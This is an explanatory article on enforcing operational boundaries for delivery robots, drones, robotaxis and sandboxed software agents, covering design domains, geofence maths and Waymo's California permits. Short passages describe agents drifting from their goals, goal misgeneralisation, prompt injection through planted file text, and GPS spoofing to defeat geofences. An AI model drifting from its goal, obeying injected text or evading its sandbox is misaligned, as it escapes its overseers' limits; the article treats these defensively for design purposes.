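# Enforcing operational boundaries on mobile robots and autonomous agents

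## What an operational boundary is and what can enforce it

An operational boundary limits where a machine may act, under what conditions, and with what resources. For example, a warehouse robot may have to keep out of a loading bay, a drone may be barred from flying near an airport, and a program may be allowed to open a company's invoices but not its payroll. For automated cars, the boundary is usually expressed as an operational design domain (ODD). The glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function".

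A written limit constrains a machine only if something compares the machine's behavior with the limit and something acts on the result. How well this works depends partly on why the machine would cross the limit. It may be lost, or it may be pursuing something on the other side.

### Two machines

A delivery robot might be permitted to work only on the pavements of one district. American regulators call such robots personal delivery devices, and the City of Boston describes them as small ground robots that carry food or other cargo, either driving themselves or controlled by a remote operator who sees through their cameras. Los Angeles limits their weight to 100 pounds and their speed on pavements to 5 miles an hour, according to the city transport department's permit rules, LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021). Most work in a restricted area such as a college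 campus, as *Towards a large-scale fused and labeled dataset of human pose* (2024) notes, and that area can be small. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study in Seoul, covered one service area of 4,705 square metres in the crowded centre, smaller than a football pitch, and another of 184,737 square metres on the outskirts. In the central area, two to five robots usually ran at a time while a company employee watched from a distance.

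The other machine is a software agent, a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model on a real computer, such as editing files and running commands. This agent is allowed to work only in one project folder. Claude Code, a programming agent, can run its commands in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits the files, networks and processes a program can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Sandboxing*, commands can by default write only in the current folder and its subfolders, but they can read almost the whole computer. To restrict reading as well, a user has to add one rule that blocks reading in the home directory and another that allows it in the project folder.

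### The parts of an enforced boundary

An enforced boundary consists of a written limit, a measurement of the machine's state, a component that acts on the measurement, a fallback, and someone with authority to change the limit.

A written limit has to be exact enough for a computer to apply. POLIS's *Technical Tutorial* (2026), from a network of European cities, contrasts rules that arrive as PDFs, e-mails and phone calls with the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), an open format in which a city publishes road closures, speed limits and geofences as files. A geofence is a boundary on a map that software compares with the machine's measured position. LADOT requires robot companies to support MDS and uses it to publish parking boundaries and special zones. For a software agent, the limit is a list of paths in a settings file. A single dot in the project's own settings means the project folder.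 Anthropic warns that the same dot in the user's personal settings means a different folder, so the project folder stays off limits to the agent.

Measurement is harder for the robot, which has to estimate its position from satellite signals, cameras or the turning of its wheels, always with some error. The operating system receives the exact path of each file that the agent's commands request. But a folder can contain a link to a file somewhere else, so the software must follow the link before it checks the path. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* makes this point about the company's desktop agent.

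The reference monitor is an old and demanding standard from computer security for the component that acts. NIST's *general reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes it as a model of the properties that any mechanism enforcing a constraint must have. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a NIST security control, lists them: the mechanism must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for complete analysis and testing. A settings file that the agent can rewrite is not tamperproof. A position check that stops running when a remote operator takes over is not always invoked. Nobody can test a large neural network completely, which is a reason not to let the model that chooses the actions be the only thing that enforces the limit.

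Claude Code needs two components to guard one folder. The operating system restricts shell commands and everything those commands start, while separate permission rules cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files. A sandbox rule against reading a file therefore does not apply to the built-in reading tool (University of Vermont, 2026).

The fallback is what happens after a refusal. When a command in the agent's sandbox tries to reach a network address outside the limit, the attempt fails and the user gets a notification. The user can then deny the request, allow it once or widen the limit permanently. Choosing a fallback for a robot is harder, because a stopped robot still occupies pavement. LADOT forbids robots to wait at kerb ramps, crosswalks and bus stops, so a robot that halts at the district's edge may stay within its boundary but break this rule. A fallback is also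 needed for when the enforcement itself fails. If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, the program by default shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox. A setting turns this into a hard failure, which Anthropic intends for organisations that require the sandbox as a security gate.

Boundaries also differ in who has authority to change them. Los Angeles can change any term of the permit at any time, and a company that objects can only give up the permit. In an emergency, the city can also order every robot out of an area until further notice. Authority over the agent's folder is more divided. Claude Code merges the lists of permitted paths from administrators, projects and users, so a user can extend where sandboxed commands may write, but the University of Vermont describes an administrator's deny rule as absolute. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office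 work, had no component that could grant an exception. Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce agent permissions to two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask, without specifying who gives the answer.

### Four strengths of enforcement

Advising gives the machine information or instructions and leaves the choice open. Penalising adds a negative consequence for crossing the boundary, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Blocking stops the action when the machine attempts it. Removing the means takes away the route, tool or password the action requires.

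| Strength | Delivery robot | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | A warning appears on the remote operator's screen near the district's edge | The prompt includes an instruction to stay in the project folder |
| Penalising | The route planner adds a cost for each metre outside the district | Training deducts reward for each write outside the folder |
| Blocking | A controller halts the wheels at the edge | The operating system rejects the write |
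| Removing the means | No road or pavement connects the district to the next one | The agent has no credential for any outside system |

Instructions and permission rules are easy to confuse in a software agent because people write both as text. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation for Claude Code, instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't affect what the surrounding program allows. In Claude Code, a rule that denies one kind of command blocks matching calls but leaves the command tool available. A rule that denies the whole tool removes it from the model's context, so the model can't call it. When rules conflict, deny rules override rules that ask the user, and both override allow rules.

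A single map can combine boundaries of different strengths. *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, from the manual for the open-source navigation system Nav2, describes a map of small cells with a number in each. The robot never enters a cell marked as occupied. It may enter a cell with a value from 1 to 99, but the higher the value, the sooner the planner tries to get it out. Another way to block a robot is a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break a limit.

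Speed assistance in cars shows much the same gradation. The European Commission distinguishes systems that inform the driver, systems that push back against the accelerator, and systems that prevent speeding, for example by reducing fuel injection. A driver can overcome the stiff pedal by pressing harder, as with any penalty. But how strongly a system intervenes is separate from who can override it. EU law requires that the driver be able to override every type and switch it off for the journey, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*, by the European road safety group ETSC. Even a system that cuts the fuel is therefore a weak boundary for a driver who wants to speed.

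Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact under shared rules, use the term "regimentation" for making violations impossible. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) models a system as states connected by paths, and regimentation closes some of the paths. Sanctions leave the paths open but discourage their use. They are imposed after a violation, and *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes their purpose as encouraging future compliance. A sanction may not affect the robot directly. If a city revokes a permit, it punishes the company, and the robot behaves differently only if the company changes the robot's software or orders.

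*Governing Governance* (2017) objects that regimentation assumes someone can build the hard constraint, and that it leaves no room for emergencies, such as when a driver has good reason to exceed the speed limit. The first objection is serious for a pavement robot, because no city will wall off the open streets it moves through. The second looks weaker, because a competent authority can be given the power to lift the constraint, though exceptions will then come only as fast as that authority responds.

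For a machine whose aims may change, the strengths of enforcement differ most in where they act. Advice and penalties work through the machine's own choice of action, so their effect depends on what it is trying to achieve. Blocking an action or withholding the means to do it can work from outside that choice. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its own products between training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, and the environment, which sets a hard limit on what it can reach. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the user, the model or an attacker causes the problem.

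### What a change of motivation is

The objective in force is what a machine is trying to achieve at a given moment, which may differ from what its designers intended. A change of motivation is any change, from any cause, in that objective or the weight given to its parts. The term does not imply that the machine has feelings. A route planner has an objective in the sense that it scores possible routes and picks the best.

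Suppose the robot's planner counts one point for each minute of travel and a tenth of a point for each metre outside the district, and takes the route with the lowest total. A shortcut with 50 metres outside adds a 5-point penalty, so the robot takes it only if it saves more than five minutes. If the company then doubles the planner's weight on time for late orders, the robot will take the same shortcut on those orders if it saves more than two and a half minutes, even though the boundary and its penalty haven't changed.

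A language-model agent usually has no such table of weights, but its priorities can also shift. *Technical Report* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. It found more drift in every agent tested when the task required adapting over a long period and the surroundings pushed the agent towards another goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents mostly kept to their goal in a simulated stock-trading job, even under pressure, but often drifted when they took over a record in which a weaker agent had already drifted.

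Re-tasking is a more ordinary way for a task to conflict with a boundary, and the new order can be legitimate. For example, a dispatcher might send a robot to an address outside its district, or a user might ask an agent to repair a fault whose cause is outside its permitted folder.

In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in what a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. A file in the project folder can carry such text, so the attack can start inside the boundary. A robot with a conventional route planner does not read text this way, but an intruder in its dispatch system could send it false orders.

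A machine can also learn a goal that differs from the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call the coin the intended objective and running right the behavioural objective. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. A delivery robot trained in a district where every pavement stops at the boundary might likewise learn to follow pavements, and nobody would notice until the city built one across the boundary. This case stretches the term a little, because the new setting exposes an objective the machine already had and changes nothing inside it.

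The people in charge of a boundary may also come to want something it doesn't allow. A robot company might decide that it needs customers in the next district, or a programmer might tire of permission prompts. Anthropic lists a user asking an agent to bypass an annoying check among the risks of its agents. If that user also has authority over the limit, they may widen it, and then there is no violation to record.

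### Error and changed aim

Crossing a boundary does not by itself show that a machine's aim has changed. A robot with a faulty position sensor, or with a map from before the boundary moved, can leave its district while its objective stays as its designers intended. An agent can write to the wrong folder because it misread a path. The crossing was an error if the machine would have stayed within the boundary given correct information.

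Machine-learning research separates the two in a similar way. Capability misgeneralisation means that a system acts incompetently in a new setting, while goal misgeneralisation means that it stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as having pursued the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

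Langosco and colleagues formally define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of the machine's recorded path, τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability if the system is a device following a fixed policy that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. They calculated both probabilities for a gridworld, a toy environment of squares, but for a robot on a real street, an investigator would have to argue from logs.

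The distinction matters because the repairs differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. Improving the world model reduces incompetent failures, but it can do harm if the goal model is biased, because the system then pursues the wrong goal more competently. For example, a better map helps a robot that leaves its district because it is lost, but it could help a robot with the wrong goal leave faster.

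The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that a wrong goal often ends in a failure of capability, and at that time nobody could show conclusively that the known examples involved a wrongly learned goal.

Error and changed aim weaken different parts of a boundary. A block that relies on a wrong position stops the robot in the wrong place, however well it is protected from tampering. A changed aim can leave the position measurement accurate but lead the robot to disregard penalties and advice, or to press whoever can widen the limit. Removing the means can work against both, since a robot with no crossing to the next district cannot get there even when it is lost. This requires the owner to have found every crossing.

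## Operational design domains: stating where a machine may work

The operating limits for a car on public roads have to describe conditions as well as places, because the same street can be within the limits on a dry afternoon and outside them in a snowstorm.

### The SAE definition and the automation levels

BSI's definition of an ODD shares its wording with J3016, a standard published by the engineering body SAE International. The fuller SAE text lists limits of environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". It applies to a driving automation system "or feature thereof", and one car can have several features, such as motorway driving and automatic parking. ASAM, an association that writes data standards for the car industry, says each feature has only one ODD. A motorway feature that works by day and by night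 has a single ODD covering both.

J3016 also grades automation from level 0 to level 5. At levels 1 and 2, a human driver supervises throughout, and a limit on where the feature works may be only advice to that driver, as Tesla's road limits were. A level 3 system drives, but someone in the driver's seat must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system must cope without human help when conditions fall outside its ODD. A level 5 system has no ODD limits. The standard for writing ODDs, ISO 34503, therefore applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, according to ISO (2023). California's rules for autonomous vehicles also start at level 3, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025).

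Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a level 3 system, has a narrow operational design domain, which Ali Shakeri of the German Aerospace Center summarises in the talk *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (2024). Drivers can activate it only in heavy traffic on German motorways, at up to 60 km/h, where there are at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnel. The system prompts the driver to take over in heavy rain, heavy fog, a snowstorm or a construction site.

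### Building a statement

ISO 34503:2023 sorts operating conditions into a tree with three main branches. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as zones and junctions. Environmental conditions include weather and illumination. Dynamic elements are moving objects, including the vehicle itself, so a limit on its speed belongs here and not under roads.

The tree supplies the vocabulary, and a statement then puts a limit on one item in it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives a small grammar for this. Each statement has the form A ⋈ d, where A is an attribute, d is a value and ⋈ is a comparison such as =, < or ≥. "Not" and "and" combine statements into a specification. A simple specification for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this:

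| Branch | Attribute | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | road type = city street |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the robotaxi | speed ≤ 65 km/h |
| Environment | Rainfall | rainfall < 5 mm per hour |
| Environment | Time of day | time ≥ 06:00 and time < 22:00 |

Because "and" joins the statements, one false statement puts the robotaxi outside its ODD. Every statement is true when the robotaxi is driving on a city street at 21:50, at 40 km/h, in 2 mm of rain an hour. If the rain increases to 7 mm an hour, only the rain statement becomes false, but that makes the whole specification false.

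The time limit shows how easily a statement can miss its purpose. If the designers chose those hours because the cameras work badly in the dark, the specification still allows driving after dark on a December evening, because it limits the time, which is easy to check, rather than the illumination, which affects the cameras.

Snow is a more serious gap, since no statement in the table mentions it. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", under which a system permits every value of any attribute that its specification leaves out. Under this assumption, the robotaxi may drive through a blizzard as long as it measures little rain. ASAM's proposed ODD language requires the writer to place every attribute in the underlying taxonomy inside or outside the boundary. But ASAM concedes that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so a specification can be complete only relative to a particular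 list, and someone has to decide how to treat unlisted conditions.

Limits that depend on each other are also awkward to express in a tree. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a 2026 paper on testing AI systems, argues that ODDs need more general structures, which can record logical relationships between their elements. For example, a car may be safe at 130 km/h by day but not by night. Shakeri's grammar can express that simple case as "not (night and speed ≥ 130 km/h)", but Shakeri leaves fuller treatment of conditional and time-dependent statements to later work.

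### Designed for, possible and present

People often use "ODD" for three different things: the conditions a system is designed for, the conditions that exist where it works, and the conditions around it now. Shakeri's formalisation separates them.

The operational domain (OD) contains the conditions that the surroundings can present. Mathematically, it is every combination of values that the attributes can take:

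OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here D₁ is the set of possible values of the first attribute, and so on. With three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day (day and night), the OD has six members. The ODD is the subset of these that satisfies the specification. If a system is designed only for motorways by day, its ODD has one member, (motorway, day). The current operational domain (COD) is the single combination that the vehicle measures at its present time and place, for example (regional, day). Then:

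COD ∈ ODD ⟺ the specification is true of COD

In this example the vehicle is outside its ODD. Nothing about its design has changed, and regional roads were always part of the OD.

Shakeri also defines a local operational domain, which is useful for planning because it gives the values at any time and place, past or future. If the imaginary robotaxi accepts a twenty-minute trip at 21:50, it passes the test at the start but will fail it at the destination. A dispatcher who checks only the current conditions will send the car out of its ODD with a passenger on board.

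The equivalence above does not guarantee that a robotaxi can handle its conditions, because the sensor readings or the specification may be wrong. Shakeri defines the COD by what the sensors measure, whereas ISO 34503 defines it as the actual conditions near the vehicle. If 7 mm of rain is falling and the sensor reads 4 mm, the formula places the robotaxi inside its ODD when it is outside. Shakeri acknowledges that measurement error needs further work. Even with accurate readings, if the designers set the rain limit too high, the robotaxi can satisfy every statement in conditions it cannot handle.

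### Conditions that nobody measures

A statement about smoke in an operational design domain has no effect if nothing measures smoke. The software can't evaluate the statement as true or false, so whether the car continues or stops depends on something else. Shakeri uses this example, noting that a vehicle may lack a smoke detector, or its sensors may work well enough in smoke for the designers to ignore it.

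Real permits contain conditions of this kind. One entry in the permit list that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published in October 2026 requires "sufficient" weather and excludes flooded highways, heavy smoke and heavy dust. A computer would need a threshold instead, such as a minimum distance the camera must be able to see. ASAM therefore wants ODD attributes to be measurable and their boundaries to be binary, so that every condition is either inside the ODD or outside it.

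A company could also get the measurement from outside the car, from a weather service or a member of staff watching the fire maps, and call its cars in. This can enforce the limit, but only as quickly and as locally as the information allows.

ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements or basic test procedures for ODD attributes. So two companies could write the same rain limit in the standard's format, even if one measures rainfall and the other estimates it from wiper speed.

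California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* fills part of the gap. It requires a manufacturer to describe how it identifies bad weather that requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. The manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving autonomously outside the ODD. It must still explain what a vehicle will do when it is outside the ODD, because a rainstorm can start while the vehicle is driving. For weather, "incapable" can only mean that the system detects the change and ends autonomous driving in a controlled way.

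### Monitoring while driving

ODD monitoring means repeatedly checking whether current conditions satisfy the specification. In the simplest version, software reads each attribute, including position, compares it with its threshold and passes the result to whatever controls the vehicle.

A useful monitor should act before the vehicle reaches a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a 2026 paper on level 4 vehicles, describes methods that detect an approaching limit and reduce what the vehicle does while its performance is still safe. For the imaginary robotaxi, this might mean slowing down at 4 mm of rain an hour instead of waiting for 5. How long a breach lasts also matters. If a passing lorry throws water over the rain sensor for one second, the specification is briefly false, but stopping in traffic would probably be worse than continuing. Shakeri's basic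 grammar cannot express a duration such as "for more than ten seconds".

Thresholds also miss inputs that are unfamiliar in ways nobody listed. A camera system trained on examples may fail on an odd reflection in perfect weather, with every listed attribute in range. Engineers can therefore add a monitor that compares incoming data with the range and distribution of the data used to design the system. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on vision-based aircraft landing, finds that both thresholds and such monitors are in use, and that their boundaries do not always match. One reason it gives is that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, which makes the ODD of a learned component hard to specify too.

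The boundary may have to move when a sensor fails. Shakeri's talk shows how a sensor requirement becomes an ODD statement. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, but at that speed the system must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. A camera alone cannot be relied on for that range at night, so the ODD states that a camera-only system must not drive at 130 km/h at night. If a car has both a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the lidar fails on a night journey, the car becomes a camera-only system and the narrower ODD should apply from that moment. Shakeri's paper suggests defining such restricted ODDs for degraded vehicles but doesn't work them out.

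The number of conditions to recognise is another problem, because building a detector for each would take enormous effort. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, could recognise them without special training. They collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts: 96 scenery elements, 55 road markings, 42 "trigger conditions" such as signs that are hard to read, 27 kinds of traffic sign and 12 weather conditions. They compared prompts on GPT-4o, then used the best prompt to compare GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Molmo.

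The best method divided the list among five prompts, each written for a specialist in one category, and asked the model to reason from set definitions before answering. The weather prompt, for example, told the model to look for precipitation, identify it and then grade it as light, moderate or heavy. Some of the other methods lowered recall, the share of pictured conditions that the model named correctly.

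This is far from a working monitor. The photographs show each concept unambiguously and mostly by day, while an ODD monitor is most useful in doubtful cases, such as rain just below the limit. Each concept has ten pictures, so one more mistake lowers its recall by ten percentage points. Recall also does not count false alarms, which would stop a robotaxi for no reason, though Ünal and colleagues did measure precision in a separate test on street images. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

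### Waymo's approved areas in California

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, states its ODD in two pages and a pair of maps. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers all types of road, including freeways, all speed limits and all hours. It also covers all rain, fog and other weather, except that the cars will not drive without a human driver when snow or ice is widespread on the road. The statement gives no numerical threshold for "widespread". The ODD is close to Shakeri's permissive assumption, since nearly everything is allowed unless the text excludes it.

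Waymo's limits were tighter at first. According to the California DMV, its first deployment permit, issued in September 2021, covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles an hour, in rain and light fog. Other companies still have much narrower limits. In the October 2026 permit list, Nuro, another driverless vehicle developer, has a speed range of 25 to 35 miles an hour in fair weather.

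On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a much larger map for Waymo and a new vehicle, the Ojai. The limits on roads, speed, weather and hours stayed the same as those in place since March. Waymo's northern area had covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, and its southern area had been mainly within the city of Los Angeles. The approval let it operate across the whole Bay Area, in Sacramento and in nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported. The new map includes parts of 17 counties listed in Gizmodo's *California Just Legalized Waymo in Some of the Nation's Most Populous Areas*.

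Waymo still could not charge for driverless rides in the new areas without approval from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger service. The commission's staff gave that approval almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approves an updated passenger safety plan and, with it, paid service in the new areas and in the Ojai. The plan covers matters such as how riders identify their car, how they get help and what happens when a child travels alone, but it does not set the ODD.

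San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, and said local governments should have a say in where the cars operate. Commission staff did not address the merits of either point. They replied that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that local control was a policy question outside the scope of this approval. Before approving the plan, however, they had asked Waymo for more information about protecting riders during major disruptions.

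Approval also does not mean that a service exists. Waymo still had to set up depots and charging sites in the new areas, as Curry (2026), in *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*, noted. Waymo can also restrict its own cars at any time, for example in certain weather or around certain road features. The power to change the boundary is therefore divided as follows:

| Who | What they can change | What it takes |
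|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Narrow its own operating area or conditions, and widen them again within the permit | Its own decision |
| DMV | Widen the permit | An amended application, an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles |
| DMV | Narrow the permit | 30 days' notice, or immediate action for an imminent hazard |
| Utilities commission | Approve paid driverless service in the wider area | An updated passenger safety plan |
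| Emergency officials | Close an area temporarily | An electronic message, after which Waymo has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area |

The power of emergency officials is new, introduced by the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer needs approval to raise the maximum speed in its permit by more than 15 miles an hour, but a smaller increase is not on the list of changes that require an amendment.

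The restrictions Waymo sets for itself are the part of this boundary most easily loosened when the company's motives change. If Waymo keeps its cars off a difficult junction as a precaution and later wants more rides, the people who set the restriction can lift it without asking anyone. They would need the DMV's approval to go beyond the permit.

On November 11, 2026, the DMV narrowed Waymo's permit by barring it from California's freeways after repeated entries into active construction zones. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo also restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it evaluated its performance.

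Under California's rules, such an order is a reduction in the ODD. That doesn't quite match the SAE sense of the term, because the order changed what Waymo may do without changing the design of its cars. Engineers built those cars for freeways, which the August statement still lists. The DMV has no component inside the cars that could stop them from entering a freeway, so Waymo has to put the ban into its own routing and keep it there, or risk suspension of its permit.

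## Geofences: turning a line on a map into a stop

A vehicle receives a ban on a road or district as coordinates in a file. Software has to compare those coordinates with the vehicle's estimated position early enough for the vehicle to stop. The geometry is simple, but stopping distances and uncertainty about the vehicle's position make the task difficult.

### The loop

As it moves, a geofenced machine repeatedly checks its position against stored polygons, which are closed shapes defined by lists of corner points. A keep-in polygon encloses an area where the machine may work, and a keep-out polygon encloses somewhere it may not go, such as a school entrance inside a permitted district. The machine is within its boundary when it is inside a keep-in polygon and outside every keep-out polygon. For a drone, each polygon can also have a minimum and maximum altitude.

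The machine then estimates its position, and the software tests whether that point lies inside each polygon. A common test is ray casting, which draws a straight line from the point in one direction, such as due east, and counts how many sides of the polygon the line crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even.

In a square district 100 metres on a side, with its south-west corner at (0, 0), a line drawn east from a robot at (30, 40) crosses the boundary once, on the eastern side, so the robot is inside. A line drawn east from (−10, 40) crosses twice, on the western side and then the eastern, so a robot there is outside. Counting crossings also works for awkward shapes. If the district is U-shaped, a line drawn east from a robot in the gap between the arms crosses both sides of the eastern arm, and the count correctly puts the robot outside.

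For a robot at (x, y) and a side running from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), the computer counts a crossing when both of these are true:

- exactly one of y₁ and y₂ is greater than y
- x < x₁ + (y − y₁)(x₂ − x₁)/(y₂ − y₁)

The first condition checks that the side crosses the line, and the second checks that it crosses east of the robot. A corner exactly level with the robot counts as south of it, so the two sides that meet there don't produce a false extra crossing.

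This answer changes only after the machine has crossed the boundary, so the software also has to predict the path, either by extending the current velocity or by checking the planned route. It should test the whole line between predicted positions, not just the positions. A drone flying at 15 metres a second, with one predicted point per second, could pass over a keep-out strip 10 metres wide without any point landing in it.

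The distance to the boundary has to be in metres, but maps often store coordinates in degrees. In Seoul, a degree of latitude is about 111 km and a degree of longitude is about 88 km. A program that used 111 km for both would overestimate the distance to an eastern boundary by about a quarter, so the robot would brake late.

If the predicted path meets the boundary too soon, the software triggers a response, such as slowing, turning, stopping or, for many drones, hovering.

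### The trigger distance

"Too soon" has a simple formula. Suppose a machine heads straight for the boundary at speed v. A total delay t passes before the brakes act, covering the position measurement, the computation and any radio link, and in that time the machine travels v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a. Stopping takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking covers v²/(2a). Finally, the machine may be closer to the boundary than it calculates, by up to the position error e. The response must therefore begin at a distance of at least

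d = v·t + v²/(2a) + e

In this example, a robot and a drone both have a position error of 3 metres. The robot has a delay of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s². The drone has a delay of 1 second and brakes at 5 m/s².

| | Pavement robot at 1.5 m/s | Drone at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, v·t | 0.75 m | 15 m |
| Braking, v²/(2a) | 0.75 m | 22.5 m |
| Position error, e | 3 m | 3 m |
| Trigger distance, d | 4.5 m | 40.5 m |

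The drone and the robot need different improvements. Delay and braking make up more than nine-tenths of the drone's trigger distance, so halving its speed reduces that distance from 40.5 metres to about 16. Halving the robot's speed saves less than a metre, because slowing down does not reduce the 3 metres of position error that make up two-thirds of its trigger distance.

These margins shrink the permitted area from every edge. If the 4,705-square-metre delivery area in central Seoul were square, each side would be about 69 metres long. A 4.5-metre margin all round would leave the robot about three-quarters of the area. The drone would have nowhere to fly at that speed, because it would need a margin of more than 40 metres on each side.

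Pavements are a harder case. If a pavement is 2 metres wide and the boundary runs along both edges, a robot with 3 metres of position error cannot establish that it is on the pavement, even when it is standing still in the middle. If the operator ignores the error and uses a smaller margin, the robot might be in the road while its software places it on the pavement. Satellite positioning of that quality can keep a robot in roughly the right district, but the robot needs something else to stay off the road.

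### Position error in real streets

Satellite receivers calculate their position from the travel times of radio signals. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, and a reflected signal travels further, which shifts the calculated position. The satellites still in view tend to lie along the street, so the error is often worst across it, the direction that matters for telling one pavement from the other.

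Wang, Groves and Ziebart (2015), in *Smartphone Shadow Matching for Better Cross-street GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments*, tested smartphone positioning at 20 places in central London. Conventional positioning was accurate to within 5 metres across the street only about 25% of the time. They then tried "shadow matching", which uses a three-dimensional city model to predict which satellites the buildings would block at each possible position, and picks the position that best fits the signals received. This raised the figure to about 54%, but the phone still often could not tell which side of the street it was on.

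A robot can carry a better receiver and antenna than a phone, and correction services can reduce satellite error to centimetres under open sky. But correction services don't remove the error caused by signals reflecting off a particular building, so the 3 metres in the worked example is optimistic for a dense city centre. The e in the formula also has to be a limit that the error rarely exceeds. If a designer uses the average error instead, the robot will often stop late.

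Lidar and maps together locate a vehicle much more accurately. In *Robust Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments Using Probabilistic Maps*, Levinson and Thrun (2010) mapped how strongly each patch of road reflected a car's infrared laser, then located the car by matching new readings to the map. Their typical error was around 10 centimetres. With e = 0.1 metres, the pavement robot's trigger distance falls from 4.5 metres to 1.6 metres.

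That is still most of a 2-metre pavement, but the formula assumes the robot is driving straight at the edge. A robot travelling along the pavement might drift sideways at only 0.2 metres a second. If v is that speed, the robot needs about 0.2 metres of margin, plus half its width. The fence becomes usable because the position is more accurate and the software counts only the motion towards the edge.

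A camera can detect the kerb directly and measure the distance to it, so the robot needs no coordinates to stay on the pavement. The edge of a delivery district is usually invisible on the ground, so the robot has to recognise buildings or other landmarks and look up where they are on a map. Wheel sensors can fill short gaps between good position fixes, but their error grows with distance travelled.

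### Old maps and false signals

Geofencing depends on two stored maps, and either can go out of date. The landmark map may no longer match the street after construction work, which makes the robot's position estimate less accurate. The boundary file may also be old, so a robot that measures its position accurately can still obey a line that the city has since moved. A robot that loses its data connection must either keep using the last file it received and risk missing a new restriction, or stop and get in people's way.

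The California DMV requires makers of automated cars to certify that they have processes for continually updating location and mapping information as the physical surroundings change. These processes must include considering reliable public information where appropriate. The rule sets no maximum age for a map.

Someone can also cause position errors deliberately by transmitting imitation satellite signals. The rest of the loop works normally, but the machine stops in the wrong place or fails to stop. Jamming, which drowns out the real signals, is easier to notice because the position disappears. One defence against false signals is to compare the satellite position with other sensors. If satellite positioning shows a pavement robot moving 50 metres in a second and its wheel sensors show 1.5 metres, the software should reject the satellite reading. A false position that drifts slowly is harder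 to catch this way.

A person who wants the limit gone therefore has a way around it that leaves the machine's objective and the stored boundary untouched.

### A drone fence that can cut the power

With Safeguard, NASA tried to build an aircraft geofence to something like the reference-monitor standard. *SAFEGUARD: An Assured Safety Net Technology for UAS* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) describes a unit that runs independently of the autopilot and monitors a drone against rules set before the flight, including keep-in and keep-out regions and limits on altitude and speed. The designers limited it to a small set of functions that engineers can verify, and allowed for additional positioning sources where GPS alone is not reliable enough.

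If the drone is about to break a limit, Safeguard can end the flight by cutting power to the motors. That decision doesn't depend on whether the autopilot has a new destination, has a software fault or gives more weight to speed, as long as Safeguard still has a correct position and control of the power.

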